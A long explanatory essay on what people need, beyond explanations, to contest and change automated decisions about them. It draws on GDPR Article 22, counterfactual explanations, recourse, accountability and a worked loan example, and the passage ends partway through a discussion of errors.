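# What people need, beyond explanations, to contest and change automated decisions about them

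## Automated decisions, explanations and a loan example

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to make decisions about individual people, such as whether to lend, whom to interview and how much benefit to pay. An automated decision is one that the software makes without a person weighing the case. The decision subject is the person the decision concerns. The deciding organisation is the company or public body that uses the software and answers for the result. An adverse decision refuses, ends or reduces something the decision subject wants or needs.

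An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet, in a case that reached the EU's highest court. The contract would have cost her only 10 euros a month, and her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

Since about 2016, much research and law has responded to such cases by trying to give people an explanation. But a person who learns why an organisation refused her may still have no way to get the refusal reversed or to do better next time. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied what else she needs, and some basic vocabulary helps in following their work.

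### From features to a decision

In most of these systems, a model computes a numerical score from recorded facts about a person, called features, such as income or length of employment. The organisation making the decision then compares the score with a cut-off. Developers usually build the model from past cases, using a training procedure that adjusts the weights on the features until the model's outputs are as close as possible to known outcomes, such as whether earlier borrowers repaid.

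Take an invented lender with a very simple model:

Score = 30 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 8 × missed payments + 2 × years in current job

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has two missed payments on record and has held her job for four years. Her score is 30 + 30 − 16 + 8 = 52, eight points short, so the lender refuses her.

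Anyone can read this formula and see what moved the score. Some models in real use, such as decision trees, can also be read this way, by tracing the path from an applicant's details to the result. Many others are too complex for that. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from just three facts about each student. Even that network had 941 weights, and a student could not learn much from reading them.

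### Two kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each feature a weight for its influence on one decision. The weights only make sense against some point of comparison. Suppose the lender compares our applicant with a typical applicant who earns 3,500 euros, has missed no payments and has five years in the job. That person scores 75, which is 23 points more than our applicant. The attribution divides this gap into 5 points for income, 16 for missed payments and 2 for time in the job.

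With a formula this simple, the numbers are exact. For complex models, developers use methods such as Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features, or LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to the one in question. Wachter and colleagues were wary of local methods like LIME because a formula that fits well near one applicant may be arbitrarily bad further away. They drew a curve on which the line fitted at the same point slopes up or down depending on how wide a range it has to cover. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, goes further, arguing that after-the-fact approximations are too unreliable to identify or overturn unfair decisions, and would restrict full automation to models that people can read directly.

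That objection has less force against the other main kind, counterfactual explanations, which describe what feature values would have produced a different decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. Anyone with access to the model can check such a statement exactly by entering the changed values. Our lender tells its applicant that 800 euros more a month would have been enough. This is true, because with an income of 3.8 her score is 60.

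It is also one of several true statements the lender could have made:

| Monthly income (euros) | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (as recorded) | 2 | 4 | 52 | refused |
| 3,800 | 2 | 4 | 60 | approved |
| 3,000 | 1 | 4 | 60 | approved |
| 3,000 | 2 | 8 | 60 | approved |

Which of them the applicant hears depends on how the lender searches. In the method of Wachter and colleagues, the trained model *f* stays fixed and a program looks for an altered person *x′* who makes this sum as small as possible:

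λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The left-hand term is a penalty for missing the target score *y′*, here 60. The right-hand term is the distance between the altered person and the real one, *x*. The program raises λ, the weight on the penalty, until the altered person's score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically lie from the median, and adding up the results. A change of a given size then counts for less on a feature where people differ a lot. Using this measure also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

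Suppose that among this lender's applicants the median absolute deviation is 1,000 euros for income, one for missed payments and three years for time in the job. The three routes to 60 are then at distances of 0.8, 1 and about 1.3, so the search returns the income route. If incomes varied only half as much, that route would be at a distance of 1.6, and the applicant would hear about her missed payments instead, even though nothing about her or the scoring formula had changed.

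The choice of distance measure can also produce nonsensical counterfactuals. When Wachter and colleagues used a plain squared distance on the law students and allowed race to take only its two recorded values, the search for a student with an average predicted score returned one with a grade-point average of −1.6 and another with 8.4. Rescaling each feature by its spread brought the grades back into a normal range. The researchers recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, because the nearest one may involve a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change.

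### Recourse, contestation and human review

A refused person may want two quite different things. Recourse is the ability to get a better decision in future by changing one's own circumstances. Contestation is asking for a decision already made to be reversed because it is wrong or unfair, and a decision system has contestability if people can do this in practice. The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, put the difference in terms of time: recourse looks forward to the next decision and contestation looks back at the last one. (They use "contestability" more narrowly, for the information a person needs as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked.)

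Recourse and contestation also start from different attitudes. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, and looks for one, assumes the decision was sound. Someone who contests a decision suspects it was not, and faces an organisation that may prefer not to find its own mistake. They therefore need different information. The applicant needs to know which features she can change, while someone alleging discrimination needs to know about features such as race, gender or age, which she cannot easily change and which should not have counted. Huang and Grote conclude that no one should expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes. That seems right as a rule, although the sets of features can overlap. For example, a borrower can dispute a recorded missed payment and can also avoid missing payments in future.

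In human review, a person with the power to change an automated decision reconsiders it. Review is one means of changing a decision, and it can happen with or without a complaint. A complaint can also succeed without human review. For example, a lender can correct a wrong entry and run the model again without anyone exercising judgement over the result.

### How explanation came to dominate

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. That year, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman published a paper on it with "right to explanation" in the title. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the regulation contains no such right. Others argued for a "right to legibility", and some, including Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, doubted that explanation was the remedy people should seek.

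The dispute arose because only Recital 71 explicitly mentions an explanation of a decision, and recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, are not binding. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Sceptics took this to mean a general description of the system, much the same for everyone. Their opponents thought information could hardly be meaningful to a person unless it helped her understand what had happened in her own case.

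Later in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a way to avoid the dispute. They still held that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, and argued that even a binding right would cover few cases, be technically hard to fulfil and conflict with companies' interest in secrecy. They focused instead on what an explanation should help a person do, and named three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it and to change the next one. They thought counterfactuals could serve all three without disclosing a model's inner workings. They wanted organisations to provide them on request for every fully or partly automated decision, favourable or not, whether or not the law required it.

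Counterfactuals are appealing because they take little computation and a layperson can follow them. Wachter and colleagues conceded that they are no substitute for the statistical evidence needed to judge whether a model is fair, and that they may fall short where people need to know how a system works. Even so, Huang and Grote describe counterfactuals as now the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions and change future ones.

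On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU answered much of the legal question in the case of the Austrian phone customer. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she has a right to an explanation that enables her to understand and challenge the decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to explain how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to a supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The data protection site datenschutz notizen points out that the right rests on Article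 15, the right of access to one's data. Article 86 of the AI Act, a separate EU law, also gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part an AI system played in a decision.

The question before the court was what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell the customer, not whether she should have had the phone contract.

### What Article 22 guarantees

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, paragraph 3 requires the organisation to provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point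 of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself lay down suitable safeguards.

Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), treats contestation as the core remedy for automated decisions and proposes using it to determine how much transparency the law requires. This reverses the earlier debate, which started with explanations and then considered their use.

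Wachter and colleagues found four ways to read paragraph 3 of Article 22. A person might decide the case afresh without the software, or decide with the software's assessment in hand. A person might only check the inputs and let the software decide again. Or, if people can invoke the three rights separately, the software might reconsider a contested decision with no person involved. An applicant who obtains a new decision from a person loses Article 22's protection against it, because that decision is no longer solely automated. Wachter and colleagues also noticed that the duties to inform people in Articles 13 to 15 refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3. On their reading, an organisation need not tell people that they have a right to contest.

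Its wording is also under negotiation. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus, under which Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026), so the 2016 text stands for now.

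### The namesake's missed payment

The loan applicant knows that a salary 800 euros a month higher would have got her the loan. Neither she nor the lender knows that one of the two missed payments on her record belongs to another person with the same name. If the entry were corrected, her score would be 30 + 30 − 8 + 8 = 60, and the lender's rule would approve her on her present salary.

The explanation is accurate, but it leads her to the wrong remedy. If she trusts it, she will seek a raise of about 27 per cent, which may take years, when she could have asked for the false entry to be corrected. Even if she gets the raise, the entry stays on her record, where it can count against her with the next lender.

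Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help with this kind of error. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but organisations do not have to say which data mattered to a decision, so a person might have to check thousands of entries. A counterfactual would narrow the search. In their example, someone who is told that low income led to the refusal can object that the lender has her income wrong. This works if the error is in the feature that the explanation names. But our applicant's income is correct, so hearing about it gives her no reason to check her payment history.

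Huang and Grote make the same point with the example of Aisha, a mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because its records wrongly show too high a debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation that stated the required ratio would expose the mistake, because she can calculate her own. But such errors are more or less random, and nothing ensures that the bank will choose a counterfactual that reveals them. Huang and Grote think it is easier and more reliable for the bank to ask her whether the record is correct and up to date, then run the application again.

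## What agency and accountability ask of a decision system

If the lender had asked the applicant whether her payment record was correct, she could have got her loan without needing an explanation. Whether the lender should have asked depends on what organisations owe the people they make decisions about, and most arguments about that start from either agency or accountability. Agency is a person's ability to form aims and act on them effectively. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, answer questions and face consequences.

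### Keeping responsibility with people

Concern about agency in computing is older than the debate about explanations. In *Human agency and responsible computing* (1992), Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that people are always responsible for what a computer does, because computers have no intentions of their own. They wanted designers to avoid two practices that can obscure this responsibility. One is giving operators such mechanical roles that they barely understand what their work is for and stop feeling answerable for the result. The other is making the system look and talk like a person, so that the computer seems to be making the decisions. *User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals.

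Both works are mainly about the people who use computers, such as loan officers. A decision subject may never use the system, but she depends on people who do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes how automation has changed the way several countries handle student loans, benefits, fines and taxes. Officials who used to apply the rules to individual cases have lost much of their discretion to the managers and computer experts who turn the rules into software. The officials a citizen can still talk to have little opportunity to change a decision.

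Floridi and Sanders proposed in 2004 that software could be accountable without being morally responsible, roughly as a dog is, because people can correct a dog that behaves badly and can modify or delete a program. Critics such as Johnson replied that this draws attention away from the people who build and deploy the software. Whichever side is right, deleting the scoring model would not get the loan applicant her loan, and the model cannot compensate her for the months she lost. She needs a person or an organisation that can do both.

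### Being able to plan

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from long-term planning. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a better-paid job, and the job to look after a family. Being refused the loan disrupts all of these plans. A person who cannot expect to put such setbacks right also has little reason to make long-term plans. They call the ability to put them right recourse, and they use the word more broadly than most. It covers both changing one's circumstances to get a better decision and getting wrong data corrected, the second of which they call appeal.

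Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano treat recourse as a "modally robust" good, one that delivers some benefit across a range of possible circumstances, not just the actual ones. In Pettit's example of friendship, a friend would still favour you if things went badly, so a fair-weather friend who does you the same favours today does not give you the same good. By this standard, an applicant who gets a refusal reversed because she happened to reach a sympathetic clerk was lucky. She has recourse only if some route would have been open to her whichever clerk she reached. For readers who do not share Pettit's focus on consequences, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add a Kantian argument that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose ends and direct one's own life, and that this capacity also depends on being able to plan.

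A single decision can affect a person's livelihood. In a New Jersey survey, 42 per cent of people whose driving licences the state had suspended reported losing their jobs. Of those, 45 per cent could not find another, and 88 per cent of the people who did find one said they earned less. Given these figures, a person might reasonably fear a decision she cannot undo, though they do not show whether a way to challenge the suspension would have prevented any of these losses.

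The argument does not show that every refusal should be reversible. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only remedy is risky surgery. A firm refusal with a clear reason can help people plan, because they can stop waiting and try something else. Planning becomes hard when people cannot tell whether a refusal is final, or when the refusal rests on a mistake they cannot correct.

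For this reason, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want every list of suggested changes to include an instruction to appeal if the person believes she already meets the conditions, along with whom to contact. This would help our loan applicant only if the lender listed fewer missed payments as one of the ways to get approved.

### Real options

Suppose two people apply to the same lender and both fall 800 euros a month short of approval. One can take extra shifts, but the other can't because they look after a sick parent in the evenings. The lender chooses explanations using a distance measure that puts both applicants 0.8 from approval, even though only one of them can realistically reach it.

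Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, use the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to describe this difference. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, not just formal permission. Disability, discrimination, where people live and much else affect how well they can turn the same resources into opportunities. Sen's followers call these conversion factors. On this view, a person has recourse only if she has a real opportunity to take at least one of the steps offered. Designers can misjudge whether she does. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that earlier researchers had classed having a savings account as something an applicant can change, which may not be true of an undocumented immigrant.

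Sullivan and Verreault-Julien conclude that recourse involves recommending rather than explaining. An explanation should help someone understand a decision, while a recommendation should help her choose among her options. If a lender's model relied mostly on an applicant's age, useful advice about paying off debt would give her a false idea of why the lender refused her. A lender that offered only achievable steps could therefore hide a biased model, perhaps unintentionally.

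Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would limit how burdensome an organisation's recommendations can be, because a person who fails to follow an unreasonable suggestion may blame herself. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien reply that organisations rarely know enough about someone's life to decide what is too hard for her, and that she may lose a real option if they leave it out. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the notice that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano drafted for very burdensome recommendations still names the easiest route and only warns that it may be too burdensome.

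The capability approach explains well what a usable option is, but it is less helpful in explaining why a lender should have to provide one. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien acknowledge that they assume recourse is desirable and ask what would make it better. The duty to provide recourse needs another basis, such as the argument from planning or a right that people hold against institutions.

### Informed self-advocacy

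*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues for such a right, and one of its cases concerns schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced a scoring model called IMPACT to identify poor performers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. After the city fired colleagues of hers, Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

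Vredenburgh thinks the teachers lacked what she calls informed self-advocacy, a cluster of three abilities:

- representation, the ability to put one's interests and values to the people who make the rules
- agency, the ability to adjust one's conduct to the rules in order to reach one's goals
- accountability, the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions put right.

The second and third support each other. Spending two years qualifying for a job makes sense only if a person can be fairly confident of getting a mistake corrected at the end.

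On her account, these abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, either because the institution has coercive power or because it distributes something people can hardly do without. A protection counts as a right only if it serves an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes no intolerable burden on anyone affected.

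The explanations she has in mind differ from the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed. To plan, people need the rule and general knowledge of what causes the outcome the organisation cares about, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. To contest a decision, they need the rule and the organisation's reasons for thinking it appropriate. For example, some employers treat credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness when hiring. An applicant who hears only that her credit score counted against her is unlikely to guess that it was used to judge her trustworthiness, or to know that it is a doubtful measure of it.

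Vredenburgh argues that, for most people, evidence of unfairness is not an adequate substitute for an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, was qualified for all of them and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Behm could therefore challenge the employers without receiving an explanation, but Vredenburgh points out that most people in his position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have known what the score meant.

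She is surely right about that, but she concludes too much from the case, which is better evidence for usable information backed by help than for explanation in particular. A leaked score, an expert and a public body with the power to investigate were enough to start a challenge. An applicant with a full explanation but no expert or public body to help might have been unable to start one.

### When someone else has set the goal

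A person who follows a lender's advice is working towards the lender's idea of a good borrower. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on recourse usually starts with a target already fixed, such as admission, credit or employment, and leaves out how that target came to seem worth pursuing.

Ji takes the terms "opting" and "drifting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they face a transformative and largely irreversible choice as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. They drift when they end up in a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji worries that people can drift while appearing to opt. An institution defines need as a predicted cost, or merit as a score, and ranks the resulting paths. A person then picks from the list and feels that she has chosen. In one of Ji's examples, a student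 takes up computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reducing the simple coding work on which beginners used to start. A wealthy student can recover from such a mistake, but one with little money and few people to ask may not.

Ji argues from concepts and illustrative cases, so the paper doesn't show how often this happens. The objection also has limited force against our lender, because the applicant wanted a loan before she had heard of the scoring formula. It has more force where a school, a job centre or a careers service uses predictions to steer people, because the system can then shape what they aim for.

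Representation, the ability that work on recourse discusses least, is a partial answer. US federal agencies, for example, must publish proposed rules with their reasons and invite comments before adopting them. Vredenburgh thinks private companies should take people's interests into account, but does not think they generally owe people an equal say. Ji would go further when a recommended path fails, and asks institutions to keep records of the assumptions behind their recommendations, let people revisit decisions and help them return to paths they gave up. Ji calls this counterfactual reparation.

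### Explanation as the first part of accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens analyses accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a company and a court. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises his account: the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

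In the loan case, the lender could explain itself by telling the applicant that 800 euros more a month would have been enough. She could then ask where the two missed payments came from. Someone with authority would check the entries and judge that one of them belongs to another person. The lender would then correct the record, approve the loan and perhaps compensate her for the delay. If the process stops after the explanation, the lender has described its decision without having to answer for it. The applicant is also a weak forum on her own because she can question the lender but cannot make it reply, which is one reason to involve regulators and courts.

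Research on explanation has paid little attention to these later parts. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) reviewed a small set of survey papers on explainable AI and sorted the information that explanations can contain into ten categories. Nearly every paper covered the reasons for an individual decision, but at most two mentioned who was responsible for a model. They also counted what people could do in response to an explanation, and found only six distinct actions outside the explanation system, including ones as simple as asking another person for help.

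Even a determined forum may struggle to find the right person to question, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom later died. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports, and the researchers who investigated found it hard to blame any single person. In the loan case, a credit agency may have matched the payment to the wrong name, a software firm may have built the model and the lender may have chosen the cut-off. Each could truthfully tell the applicant that another party contributed to the refusal.

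### How explanations can shift blame

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can make this worse by making the wrong parties look responsible, including the software. People normally decide whether to blame someone by judging that person's reasons for acting, so a program that appears to give reasons for its decision may seem a proper target for blame. Earlier experiments found that people blame software that makes bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges.

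The other is the decision subject. An explanation that tells her how to get a better result suggests that she understands the system and has some control over it. If she is refused again, observers may think she could have prevented it. But her control may be an illusion. Lima and colleagues give the example of a borrower who learns that she has too little collateral but has no way to get more. They also point to US employment law, where people who allege deliberate discrimination carry the burden of proof. If these people receive explanations, they could appear to have the means to prove their claims, and so the burden could stay with people who neither control nor understand the software.

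Lima and colleagues built this argument from existing philosophy and psychology and did not run an experiment. The studies of blame provide some direct support for the claim about software. The claim about decision subjects is more of an inference, although it fits Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry about burdensome advice and self-blame.

An organisation can also shift blame on purpose. Rubel and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when someone uses an algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect action, so that the algorithm seems responsible. Suppose our lender writes to its applicant, "The system determined that you do not meet the criteria." This is accurate, but it doesn't mention that people at the lender made the choices behind the decision. An equally accurate and more candid letter would say, "We decided to deduct eight points for each missed payment, we set the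 cut-off at 60, and we did not check whether the payments were yours."

A lender that automates its decisions can still answer for them. Automation becomes a way of laundering responsibility only when the software gives the lender an excuse not to answer, and a polished explanation can serve as that excuse as well as a vague one. Lima and colleagues therefore prefer models that people can read directly to explanations added afterwards, and they want binding regulation because they doubt that companies will accept blame voluntarily.

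### The double-standard objection

A human loan officer may be unable to say why she made a decision, or may sincerely give a reason that played no part in it. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues argued that people who demand transparency from algorithms often hold them to a higher standard than they hold humans. Huang and Grote describe a broader version of this objection, that a right to explanation would require more than service industries, public bodies or even the best scientific practice now achieve. Taylor (2024) adds that explanations of algorithms can ignore context or miss the factors that determined the decision.

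In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) conclude that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. They argue against, among others, a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by MINT Research, a philosophy research group with which both are affiliated (*Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*).

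Vredenburgh answers the accusation of a double standard by applying the right she defends to human bureaucracies too. She opens her article with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and finally execute a man without ever telling him the charge. She also thinks institutions can bear the burden, because some already do. Under British guidance, employers should have clear disciplinary rules and record the reasons for any action they take, and British law requires them to give reasons for a dismissal on request.

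She also does not demand a trace of every calculation. A high-level account of the rules is often enough to expose a fault. The Australian government's software looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Many recipients had seasonal or irregular work, so the software assigned them income in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Knowing this method is enough to see why it produced false debts.

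The objection succeeds against a demand that organisations explain the full workings of a model in every case. Vredenburgh herself leaves open how many employment decisions call for an explanation. But the objection does not justify a lender leaving a false record in place. If a human loan officer had confused two customers with the same name, people would expect her to correct the mistake once somebody pointed it out. The applicant is only asking an automated lender to do the same.

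### The burden on individuals

Rights of this kind help only people who use them, and using them takes time, energy, money and often a knowledgeable friend. The people automated decisions hurt most may have the least of these. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise this objection to their own argument. Recourse may distract from the real problem, which is that a single refusal could be disastrous for so many people. An organisation might also tell people who did not appeal that the outcome is their own fault.

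They answer that a society can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time, and that some people already have recourse. Wealthy people pay lawyers to get parking tickets dismissed, and well-connected people call in favours to get jobs. The choice, they argue, is how to distribute something that the privileged already have.

This reply is only half convincing. It shows that the present distribution is unfair, but confident and well-advised people could easily be the main users of a new complaints procedure too. That depends on how much of the work the procedure leaves to the individual. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that relatives or appointed representatives should be able to act for someone. They imagine a hospital patient on morphine who can concentrate for only a few hours a day, and whose insurer has wrongly labelled a treatment "non-routine". Vredenburgh wants experts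 to provide explanations free of charge.

People who contest a decision should not also have to audit the system that made it. Huang and Grote point out that someone who contests a decision has to find the error in it herself, whereas showing that a model is reliable in general is a job for its developers and the organisations that use it. Organisations can also learn from people who have no good option. If a lender counted how often even the easiest route to approval was unreasonably hard, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose, a high number would be a sign of a problem beyond the individual cases.

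### Five tests

These arguments differ on whether people have a right to an explanation, but they lead to much the same conditions for a person to have some control over a decision. The tests below cover what happens to one person after a decision. They do not settle whether the organisation's goal was sensible, which is Ji's question and requires the public to have a say in the rules.

1. The person learns of the decision in time to do something about it. This follows from the argument about planning, since nobody can plan around a decision she has not heard of. Behm learned his test result from a friend, by luck. A notice that arrives after the deadline for complaints, or once the job has gone to someone else, also fails.

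2. She gets information she can use. Vredenburgh's account of self-advocacy supports this, and so does the capability approach, because information about steps that are closed to her is of no practical use. The double-standard objection limits what the test requires. Our lender could pass by showing the applicant the two payments it counted and asking whether they were hers, without disclosing its whole model.

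3. She can start a process, or someone can start it for her. In Bovens's terms, this gives her a way to put questions to the organisation. The capability approach adds that a formal right is not enough. An online form in a language she cannot read fails the test, as does a procedure that only a lawyer could follow.

4. The process can change the outcome. This comes most directly from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, for whom the good in question is the dependable reversal of harmful decisions. It does not mean that every complaint should succeed. It means that a well-founded one should succeed regardless of who handles it. Friedman and Kahn's warning about mechanical roles applies here, because an employee who can only read the score back to the applicant cannot help her.

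5. Someone must answer for errors and repair them. Bovens's account supports this through the judgement and the consequences that follow an explanation, and the danger of agency laundering is a reason to name the responsible organisation in advance. Repair starts with the person's own case and may include what she lost while the wrong decision stood. It should also extend to the cause. If the lender approves the loan but nobody finds out how the payment came to be on her record, the same mismatch can happen to the next applicant who shares a name with someone else.

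## What evidence people need to challenge a decision

The loan applicant's case is unusually easy to prove. Once she sees the two missed payments, she can use her bank statements to show that one of them isn't hers. Most people who suspect a mistake don't know what kind of mistake to look for. If the organisation gives them only an explanation, their chances of a successful challenge depend on how much an explanation can prove.

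### Explanations that expose an error

The most convincing example of explanations being useful comes from medicine. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about the two illnesses can tell that something is wrong. Patients with asthma did have better outcomes in the records, but this was because they monitored their breathing and came to hospital early, and because staff saw them as high-risk and treated them quickly. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have stopped giving that care to the asthma patients it was helping.

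Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, use this case to show how explanations usually help people find errors. People compare what the model relies on with what they already know, and suspect the model if the two conflict. In another of their cases, researchers used LIME to study a model that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, and found that it relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background, which people can recognize as a bad rule without training in machine learning.

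Selbst and Barocas accept that intuition is powerful, but they think it helps little where machine learning is most valuable, in finding patterns that people would not have guessed. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, even a doctor could not have said at once whether the link was a real discovery or an accident of the data. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs, which may reveal something about those employees or may be a coincidence. People are also quick to invent a story that fits the pattern. While writing about the wolves, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been just as compelling with the animals swapped.

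They would therefore look beyond the model to records of how developers built it, including the options the developers rejected. These records can help a regulator judge whether a model's rules are reasonable. An applicant who was refused a loan has a narrower question, which is whether the lender got her own case wrong. Even if she is right that a rule is strange, that may not settle the question.

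### Two standards for a correct decision

People need a standard to judge whether a decision is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use the organisation's own aims. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. They call a decision "normatively correct" if it meets the organisation's aim in the individual case, whether or not the aim is a good one.

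A bank cannot know whether an applicant will repay, so it sets a threshold, τ, for how likely repayment must be before it will lend, and thereby accepts some risk of mistakes. A decision is epistemically correct if it applies this threshold to the true probability of repayment among people with the applicant's features. In practice the bank has only a model's estimate of that probability, and the recorded facts it applies the model to may be false.

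| Decision | The bank approves the loan if |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | the applicant will in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > τ, where *p* is the true probability and *x* her true features |
| Actual | *q*(*z*) > τ, where *q* is the model's estimate and *z* the recorded features |

These standards can give very different results. Suppose a bank requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and 70 out of every 100 people with certain features repay. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, although 70 of the refusals are normatively incorrect.

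If our lender's formula is sound, the refusal fails the epistemic standard, because the applicant's true record scores 60. Whether the refusal also fails the normative standard depends on whether she would have repaid, which nobody will find out unless she gets the loan.

Judging organisations by their own aims is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation a lender will find it hard to defend a decision that doesn't meet its own standard. But this approach leaves out complaints about the standard itself, for example that the threshold is too strict or that the past data reflect discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such grounds, but set them aside because other researchers already discuss them widely.

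### Errors that are only nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues then ask what a conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition can prove. They pair three common explanation methods with the rules of thumb people would use to judge them.

A counterfactual explanation can clash with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. For example, the researchers trained a decision tree on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records and looked for the refused applicant who had come closest to approval. This person had asked for 1,344 and would have got the loan by asking for 1,382. It is hard to think of a good reason for a lender to refuse the smaller request but approve the larger one. The researchers had deliberately let the tree grow without limit, and it performed poorly. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everybody would have been right in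 about 70 per cent.

If the requests for 1,344 and 1,382 should get the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the explanation does not show which. Perhaps the lender was wrong to refuse 1,344, or perhaps it was wrong to approve 1,382.

A counterexample by Freiesleben and colleagues makes this precise. Each person has a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, and the chance that she repays is exactly *x*. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender should approve people from 0.5 upwards. But its model estimates the chance as 2*x* for people below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* for everyone else, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal. A neighbour at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. The applicant can rightly object that two such similar people should have got the same decision. Yet her refusal is correct, because her real chance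 of repaying is only 20 per cent. The lender's mistake was to approve the neighbour. (Freiesleben and colleagues put the neighbour at 0.25, where their own formula gives exactly 0.5 and therefore a refusal, but any point slightly higher works.)

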